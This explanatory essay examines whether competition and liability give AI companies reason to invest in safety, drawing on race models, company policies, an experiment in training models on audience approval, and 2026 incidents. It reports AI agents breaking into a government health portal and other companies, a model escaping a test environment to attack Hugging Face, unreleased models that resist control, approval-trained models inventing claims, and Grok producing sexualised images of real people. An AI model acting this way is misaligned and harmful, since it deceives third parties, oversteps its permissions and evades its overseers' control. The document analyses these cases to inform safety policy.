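The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If making the prize independent of speed is the first change, it accounts for 63 of these points, or 91%. If the companies already count all the danger they create, it accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% when Gan repeats the calculation for a race with a 25% chance of catastrophe.

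These percentages describe a scenario and do not measure what drives real companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months and the 75%. Gan assumed that racing companies would devote half their computing power to capability, then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed to make the model produce that half. The model also leaves out the income companies earn from customers during the race, so it can't show whether customers' demand for safety would slow them down.

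It does show why restraint by one company may achieve little. If one of the three adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two, free to choose, cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If a fourth company joins and all four race, the chance rises from 75% to 81%. Collina and colleagues found that an additional company usually helps a user who wants good advice, but in this model an additional company makes everyone less safe.

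Companies in Gan's model have some reason to slow down because doing so makes a catastrophe less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which this reason disappears. Suppose a company is certain that its rival will soon launch an AI with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company launches an equally risky AI first, it faces the same 10% chance but gets the prize. Making the catastrophe ten times as bad wouldn't change the company's choice, because it would be hurt equally whichever of them caused the catastrophe.

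That conclusion depends on the company's certainty about its rival. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide before the race begins whether to cooperate. They can restrain themselves if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Fear of catastrophe can therefore slow companies that believe their rivals would slow down too.

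### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

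OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. By contrast, OpenAI's older charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building highly capable AI first, and to help it instead (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

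Both newer policies fit the race models, since each makes a company's caution depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's clause also resembles the behaviour of participants who became less safe after a rival did. The clause permits weaker safeguards, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has weakened any. Gan's model gives some support to Anthropic's argument. In the model, restraint by one company achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, though it still reduces the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points.

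### Proposals to slow down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei tried to replace separate promises with a common pace. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a misbehaving swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

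Amodei proposed that each frontier company admit a team of outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Development would continue, but more slowly.

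Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman called them a great idea and said OpenAI would follow (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators, and he called for laws setting a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

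Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment research. Gan's scenario partly supports this. A shared rule that delays the finish of the race by up to a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, though the race remains very dangerous.

Competition law may get in the way of an agreement. A joint decision to slow development can look like an agreement to restrict output, which the law normally forbids because it raises prices or denies customers better products. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution could discourage companies from cooperating on safety, and he proposes legal protection for responsible cooperation. Altman thought companies could begin cooperating without an exemption. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed an exemption because it would let a few powerful companies from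 one country decide how fast everyone could advance.

The leaders of a race also gain if everyone agrees to hold their current positions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry police itself. Rivalry between countries is another obstacle. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary international cooperation was "highly unrealistic".

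### What the White House Accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of protection:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
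3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The signatories will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about the need for the public to trust that the technology works as intended. That aim fits the market argument, which depends on buyers being informed.

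The Accord is voluntary and contains no penalties or limits on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord could still make AI safer if auditors find faults and companies fix them. But in Gan's model, companies use some of the added safety to go faster. If all three raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also set their speed, the chance would fall to 4%.

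### Zuckerberg and Huang's reply

Zuckerberg and Huang reject the assumption that safety slows development. Zuckerberg expects a company that neglects alignment to fall behind, and Huang calls the choice between speed and safe products a false one. If they are right, precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model would raise a team's score instead of lowering it, so every team would choose complete safety and adding rivals would do no harm.

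This reply is plausible for safety work that saves at least as much time as it takes, such as stopping an agent from deleting engineers' files. It fails for any precaution that slows a company down, and Altman says there are some. Huamani and Chan quote him as writing that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Precautions also slowed Meta, which spent extra months working on Muse.

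Huang advises companies to pause when they notice a problem and otherwise to run fast. Pausing works best when the problem is obvious and quick to fix. A company that only suspects a problem, and needs six months to investigate it, has to decide alone whether to give its rivals that time. The advice to run fast also suits Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the companies in the race.

### The race to the top

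Amodei believes that competition can also spread caution. In what he calls the race to the top, a company adopts a good practice, shows it is workable and makes rivals look bad until they adopt it too. He says the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic can also publish safety methods for other companies to use.

According to Amodei, the pressure comes largely from the people companies want to hire. Many recruits have told Anthropic that they chose it because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

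Competition for researchers avoids one weakness of the market argument, because researchers can ask informed questions about safety work that customers never see. Companies also badly want to hire the best of them. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one engineer from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. But companies can also offer money like this instead of better practices. Competition for researchers encourages safety only if enough sought-after researchers care about it and can find out what a company does.

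The evidence that rivals copy good practice consists mostly of examples. After Anthropic published its policy for managing dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Within days of Anthropic's commitment to accept embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised to do the same, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord later recommended similar steps. However, governments were pressing companies for safety policies in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI made its promise about evaluators soon after a serious incident with its own agents. Amodei's account of recruitment also makes Anthropic, the company he heads, look good.

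A company that copies a safety policy may also drop it when keeping it hurts its business. OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment both weakened policies that had been part of the race to the top. But Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would not sell shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Researchers could test the claim by recording which safety practices spread between companies, whether those practices slow development, and whether companies keep them after a rival gets ahead.

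Amodei himself does not think that the race to the top is enough, and he wants legislation as well.

### Models that no customer chooses

Some of the most important AI models are not for sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe anyone can safely release them.

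People inside the companies are debating whether to use future frontier models only internally, or whether to train new ones at all, but Mills does not report a decision. OpenAI told her that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

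An internal model doesn't meet the market argument's fifth condition, because no customer can refuse it. Customers could still punish the company by dropping its other products, but only if they learned what had happened internally. Employees are better placed to object, though some told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

An internal model can also harm people who have never dealt with the company. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack led Amodei to call for a slower pace.

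Internal use also means that a delayed release need not slow the race. A company that keeps a model from customers for six months can spend that time using it to write code, run experiments and design its successor. The market argument treats such a delay as a sign of caution because the company loses six months of sales. But the delay may even help the company's position, because it frees computing power for research and keeps rivals from studying the model.

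Companies could still earn money from such a model by selling what it produces. An unreleased version of Claude has already helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills describes a proposal for companies to keep their most capable models inside the company and offer outsiders products for science, mathematics and business. Buyers could judge whether a proof was correct or a program worked, but not how the model behaved while producing it or what else the company was using it for.

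## Harm to people who are not customers

Harm to people who are not customers is an externality. For example, if an AI company's model breaks into somebody's computer while working on a proof for a firm, the firm has no reason to complain as long as the proof is correct. The computer's owner does, but may not have a subscription to cancel.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes a market failure in which companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is thinly spread, arrives late or is hard to trace. Many of the possible harms from AI also fall on third parties. By contrast, people who talk to a companion app for too long mostly harm themselves, and they can at least notice and stop.

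Suppose a shop pays $100 a month for an AI that writes its advertisements. The advertisements exaggerate, which adds $300 a month to the shop's profit before the fee, but the shop's customers lose $1,000 on goods that disappoint them. The shop is $200 better off, so it renews. An honest AI at the same price might add only $150 to the shop's profit before the fee, leaving it $50 better off. The company selling the honest AI would lose the sale, even though its product would spare the shop's customers the $1,000 loss.

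The shop is paying for the exaggeration, even if it never asked for it. In other cases the harm is only a by-product. For example, an agent might damage another firm's computers while researching a report. The customer only wanted the report and would be just as happy with a safer agent. Such customers give the AI company no reason to be careful, but they won't object to precautions that don't raise the price or make the agent less useful to them. A customer who wants a convincing lie or a fake nude photograph will object, because the precaution would stop them from getting it.

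### Drivers who wanted their cars to pass

Vehicle emissions tests show what competition can do when customers want something that harms other people. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' exhaust systems. A car that fails needs repairs, so most drivers want their car to pass regardless of what it emits. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less.

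A garage earns little from the test itself but may earn a great deal from the driver's later repairs. For example, servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost about $2,200 a year. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

The researchers analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 garages and other test stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and compared cars of the same model, allowing for age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. In 100,000 tests, about 7,000 cars would normally fail, and with one more competitor nearby, about 89 of those would pass. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect.

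Pass rates might be higher in districts with many stations because cars there are cleaner or mechanics learn more from one another. To check, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of city governments, universities and electricity companies. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations.

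They also used a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer just before the test, but this resets several indicators that take time to become ready again. The state allowed two unready indicators in cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so this trick was much harder with newer cars.

| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra competitor |
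|---|---|
| All cars | +0.09 percentage points |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000, with the easier test to cheat | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages | no significant change |
| Tests at established stations | +0.07 |
| Tests at stations open for a year or less | +0.29 |

New emissions-testing stations without nearby competitors were stricter than established ones. Where there were many competitors, new stations became lenient much faster, probably because they needed to win drivers and couldn't offer a lower price. Undeserved passes satisfied the drivers who got them but harmed the people who breathed the exhaust.

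Competition did no visible damage among newer cars, where cheating was difficult, which is encouraging. The effects are also small, and the researchers inferred cheating from patterns in the pass rates. Fixed prices may have made cheating more common. AI companies can compete on price, speed and capability, so they depend less on being lenient than a New York garage does.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research on carmakers that also linked fierce competition to more cheating on emissions. But competition need not increase misconduct. In a theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by serving niches, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. Less competition does not always help either. Three German carmakers cooperated to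 limit the size of the fluid tanks that diesel cars need to clean their exhaust. The smaller tanks left drivers more boot space but increased air pollution.

### Training an AI to win over an audience

An AI company might produce a dishonest model without intending to, by rewarding whatever persuades people, whereas a garage owner who passes a car that pollutes too much knows it is cheating. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The title alludes to an essay about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

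The experiment had five steps.

1. The model received a factual source and wrote a short text from it. It turned Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods into sales pitches, biographies of real candidates for Congress into campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts. The instructions told it to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source.
2. It wrote two versions of each text, along with its reasoning.
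3. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. One was Dorothy from Kansas, who loves her dog Toto and wants to see the Wizard of Oz. Each member commented on the two versions and picked one to buy, vote for or like.
4. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience had picked. In a second form of training, which they call text feedback, they also taught it to predict the audience's comments.
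5. The trained model competed against its untrained original on 1,024 new sources for each job. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked all the texts for signs of harm.

In this table, the original model's score in each contest is 50% because that would be a tie. The other figures are the shares of texts that GPT-4o flagged.

| | Qwen, original | Qwen, trained on choices | Qwen, trained on choices and comments | Llama, original | Llama, trained on choices | Llama, trained on choices and comments |
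|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales won** | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| **Votes won** | 50% | 52.4% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Populist language | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| **Likes won** | 50% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
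| Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Training made the texts more popular and usually less honest. The original Qwen or Llama pitch for a sports watch case didn't mention the material. After training with comments, the pitch described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description. A post about a bombing in Pakistan raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

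Llama's social media posts are the exception. They became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell, so audiences don't always favour made-up claims.

The paper's abstract makes the link between gains and harm look closer than it was, because two of its three examples combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% rise in sales came from Llama trained on choices alone, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama trained on comments as well. With choices alone, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, which is within the variation between repeated checks. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist language. Only the social media figures come from a single run, in which Qwen gained 7.5 points in likes while its disinformation rose by 188.6% and its encouragement of unsafe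 acts rose by 16.3%.

These percentages are also relative increases from low starting points. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is more serious. It means about 31 more posts containing disinformation in every thousand, and a company that publishes millions of posts would spread a lot of falsehoods.

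"Disinformation" has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any number that did not appear in the source, whether or not it was true. It also counted phrases such as "take back" as populist, though many people would see them as ordinary campaigning. For four of the five kinds of harm, GPT-4o's labels matched a human's in 18 of 20 sampled texts. For encouragement of unsafe acts, they matched in 16, and GPT-4o missed four of the ten texts that the human had flagged.

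### What a simulated audience leaves out

The experiment shows that rewarding approval can undermine an instruction to be truthful. A simulated audience lets researchers watch the problem develop without deceiving real shoppers or voters, but it is a poor substitute for a market in which buyers learn from experience. Simulated Dorothy never receives the watch case, so she can't discover that it isn't silicone, return it or write an angry review. The experiment therefore leaves out repeat business, which keeps sellers honest in the reputation models.

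El and Zou acknowledge that real people can use outside knowledge to punish made-up claims. That would help most with goods like watch cases, which buyers can inspect and return. A reader may never discover that a death toll was wrong, and a voter who learns after an election that a candidate's claim was false can't take back the vote.

The researchers did test one result on people, showing participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with comments, and asking which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it got with the simulated audience. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more attractive to people. It doesn't show that people liked the misleading parts, because most pitches contained no misrepresentation and the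 participants didn't buy anything. The 925 choices also came from only 38 people, so a test that treats every choice as independent would overstate how certain the result is.

The results depended on the kind of people GPT-4o mini played. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with a list of each person's age, sex, education, income and type of neighbourhood, training still made the texts more popular. Misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%. But disinformation in the campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%.

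If people let AI agents do their shopping, a seller's AI would try to persuade a buyer's AI. El and Zou point out that training against a simulated buyer would then be close to the real task. Whether shoppers benefit depends on whether their agents check claims better than GPT-4o mini did.

In each of the three jobs, the AI company's customer would be the shop, the candidate or the influencer, who gets more sales, votes or likes. The people the text misleads are third parties. AI companies can refuse such business. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the campaign task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. Some candidates would presumably have paid for a model that wins more votes, so OpenAI keeps this limit despite what those customers want.

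### Images made with Grok

Grok is the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network, X. In December 2025 it began letting all users create and edit images, and many people used it to undress women in photographs. Users posted a picture of a real woman or child with a request, and Grok posted the altered version publicly.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated just over 3 million, including about 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in a sample of 20,000.

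Most of the users who made these images got what they wanted, and at first they paid nothing. X gained attention, and during the surge its head of product announced that four days of traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. The harm fell on the people in the pictures, some of whom had to publicly ask strangers to delete the images.

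On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply, but victims and lawmakers called the restriction insulting and ineffective, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). The following week, X announced that nobody could use Grok's account on X to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website still produced such images in February.

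The scandal didn't drive users away at first. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) puts Grok's share of the American market at 1.9% in January 2025, 14% that December and 17.8% in January 2026. Most of the growth therefore came before the scandal, and an analyst attributed it mainly to promotion on X. But Kantrowitz (2026) noted that downloads surged just as news of the sexualized images broke.

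By April, Grok downloads had fallen nearly 60% from their January peak, to 8.3 million, according to Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*. Some people may have left in disgust, but the company had by then limited the feature after bans and restrictions in several countries, so others may have lost interest because Grok no longer did what they wanted. If so, customers had been rewarding the harm while governments and public outrage worked against it.

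### Agents that broke into other people's systems

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). It accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Anyone who wanted the research might have been pleased that the agent found so much. The government was harmed as the owner of the portal, and would have been harmed in the same way even if it had been OpenAI's best customer.

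The Australian government could not complain about OpenAI's breach of Medicare until it knew about it, and OpenAI took months to disclose it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, considered that far too long (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes further delays in Canberra. Albanese called the breach unacceptable, and three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He also described the breach's direct effects as minor.

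A Meta model hacked another company the same summer, days before Zuckerberg published his essay on personal superintelligence. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, count at least three recent cases of AI models breaking into other companies' systems. In another of these cases, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a closed test environment.

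Victims like these are in a better position than most. A government can pass laws, and a technology company has engineers who can trace an intrusion and lawyers who can demand compensation. But a woman who finds an altered photograph of herself may not know who made it, and suing could cost more than she would recover.

### How much of the cost a court can return

Zuckerberg and Verdon both rely on liability to make companies care about harm to third parties. This has advantages, because a company usually knows more about its own product than a regulator does, and a court doesn't have to write detailed rules in advance for a technology that changes quickly.

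How well this works depends on a short calculation. Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the probability of an accident by Δp. The accident would do harm H. The precaution is worthwhile for society if

C < Δp × H

The company compares the cost with what it expects to save in damages. It may escape liability, so q is the chance that a court makes it pay. It also can't pay out more than its assets, A. The precaution is worthwhile for the company if

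C < Δp × q × (the smaller of H and A)

If a $1 billion precaution halves a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm, it lowers the probability by half a percentage point. That saves society $5 billion on average, five times the precaution's cost.

The company has assets of $100 billion and an even chance of being held liable. Its expected saving from the precaution is 0.005 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $0.25 billion. The precaution costs $1 billion, so the company would lose $0.75 billion on average by taking it and has no financial reason to do so.

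| Change to the example | Company's expected saving | Worth $1 billion to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25 billion | No |
| A court is certain to hold the company liable | $0.5 billion | No |
| The company has assets of $500 billion | $1.25 billion | Yes |
| An insurer covers the whole harm and lowers the premium for careful companies | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| An insurer covers the whole harm but can't tell which companies are careful | $0 | No |

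In this example, the company's limited assets cut its incentive to a tenth of what society would want, and doubt about liability then halves what remains. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for the harm it might do. The row in which liability is certain also applies to a company that expects the disaster to ruin it anyway, through lost customers or lost trust. Such a company would still save only $0.5 billion.

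*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, quotes an anonymous participant who calls this "a dangerous externality". The participant reasoned that developers could gain trillions of dollars from an AI able to automate the economy, but nobody would hold them liable for the casualties if it escaped human control. This was one person's comment, not a finding of the study, but the calculation supports it.

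When a company can afford to pay for an accident, the deterrent effect of liability depends only on how likely the company is to be held liable. A company with $100 billion could easily pay for $50 million of damage to another firm's computers, and that firm would probably sue. Liability can therefore work well for intrusions like those of 2026, if the victims discover them.

Small losses to many people are harder to recover. Suppose an AI product costs a million people $500 each and only 1% of them make a successful claim. The company pays $5 million for $500 million of harm, so it has no financial reason to spend $10 million preventing all of it. In Tsoy's model, too, firms buy less safety training when more of the cost of accidents falls on people who can't claim it back.

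### Lawsuits and liability law in late 2026

Contract, criminal and tort law already apply to AI companies, but Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear whether this is enough. A victim may have to show which design choice caused the harm, but companies don't publish full information about how they manage risks. The company that trains the model may also share responsibility with the company that builds it into a product, the one that deploys the product, and the user who types the request. Assigning responsibility is even harder when AI agents act with little human supervision.

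VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) considers who might have to answer for the breach at Medicare, which manages health data for more than 27 million people. The law firm Sparke Helmore examines how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might apply in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. Those laws were developed to deal with human intruders, and computer crimes often require an intention that is hard to attribute to a company whose agent did something nobody had asked for.

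On 23 November 2026 the states of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over sexualised images made with Grok, which is developed by SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI). According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia argues that the companies deliberately kept safeguards weak to attract tens of millions of users. The state also says that limiting the image feature to subscribers didn't stop the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable".

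The company replies that such material is abhorrent and has no place in its products, that it adjusts its protections as abusers change their methods, and that the people who make the images should be prosecuted. It has sued users in at least three federal cases. Those users share the blame, but suing them one at a time does little to change a product that can make hundreds of thousands of images a day, and many users have too little money to compensate anyone.

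Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. At that rate, 10,000 violations would cost the companies $25 million. A court would have to find 400,000 violations for the total to reach $1 billion. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February valued xAI at $250 billion.

The legal basis of the suits also fits the victims poorly. Virginia accuses the companies of misleading consumers about safeguards against harmful images, but a woman in one of the pictures might never have used X or read its promises. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Oregon goes further and argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. If a court accepts that argument, a company could be liable for a careless design even if it had made no promises about safeguards.

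Victims are also suing directly. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action in a federal court in California. A class action combines many people's claims into one case, which makes it worthwhile to sue over harms that would be too expensive to pursue separately. The state suits were unresolved in early December, so they don't yet show what a company has to pay when its customers use its AI to harm other people.

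A 2024 European Union directive extends liability for defective products to software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't need to have bought the product or to prove that the company was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume the product was defective.

This deals with part of the problem that Bengio and colleagues describe, but the directive mainly covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or an invasion of privacy by itself. A company whose servers an agent had attacked would usually need to rely on other laws, as would many of the women in Grok's pictures. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

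New reporting rules could help victims too. Bengio and colleagues note that California and the European Union now require companies to report certain serious AI incidents. These reports make it more likely that a company will be held liable, because people can't sue over accidents they don't know about.

### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Ordinary damages compensate the victim. Courts in the United States can add punitive damages, mainly for malicious or reckless behaviour. In theory, these can make up for the times a company escapes liability. If courts hold a company liable only half the times it causes harm, doubling the damages restores its full incentive to be careful. Doubling doesn't help in the trillion-dollar example, because the company runs out of money long before it has paid the ordinary damages.

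Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes an accident small enough for the company to pay for. The damages would reflect how much worse the accident might have been. Dangerous systems may cause such accidents before they cause a disaster that the company could not pay for.

Suppose the $1 billion precaution also halves a 10% chance of a smaller accident that does $100 million of harm. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident add only $2.5 million to the company's expected saving. A court would have to award about $30 billion in punitive damages to make the precaution worth its cost. That is 300 times the harm, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Weil's proposal would therefore need a change in the law. A jury would also have to estimate the probability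 of a disaster that hadn't happened, and the proposal can't work if the first serious accident is the disaster itself.

Weil also recommends compulsory insurance, which would make an insurer's money available to compensate people who are harmed. An AI company would have to buy cover before training or releasing a dangerous model. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the company, charge more for risky practices and refuse to insure the worst ones. Drivers in most countries already need insurance for the harm they do to others, partly because many of them couldn't pay for a serious crash themselves.

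Insurers have so far been cautious about covering AI. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use standard policy wording to exclude claims about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, from ordinary business liability cover. Specialist firms sell separate policies for AI errors, but their limits are tiny compared with the losses in the trillion-dollar example. Insurers normally set prices from records of past accidents, and they have no such records for a disaster that has never happened.

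American law requires nuclear operators to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors have to contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. A similar pool would give AI companies a financial reason to report a reckless rival, but a trillion-dollar disaster would cost about 60 times as much as the nuclear scheme can pay.

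An insurer would also need to know how carefully a company trains and monitors its models. If it can't tell, it has to charge careful and careless companies the same premium, and the careful ones save nothing. An insurer could ask for the kind of access that Anthropic has promised to outside evaluators, and charge companies more if they refuse.
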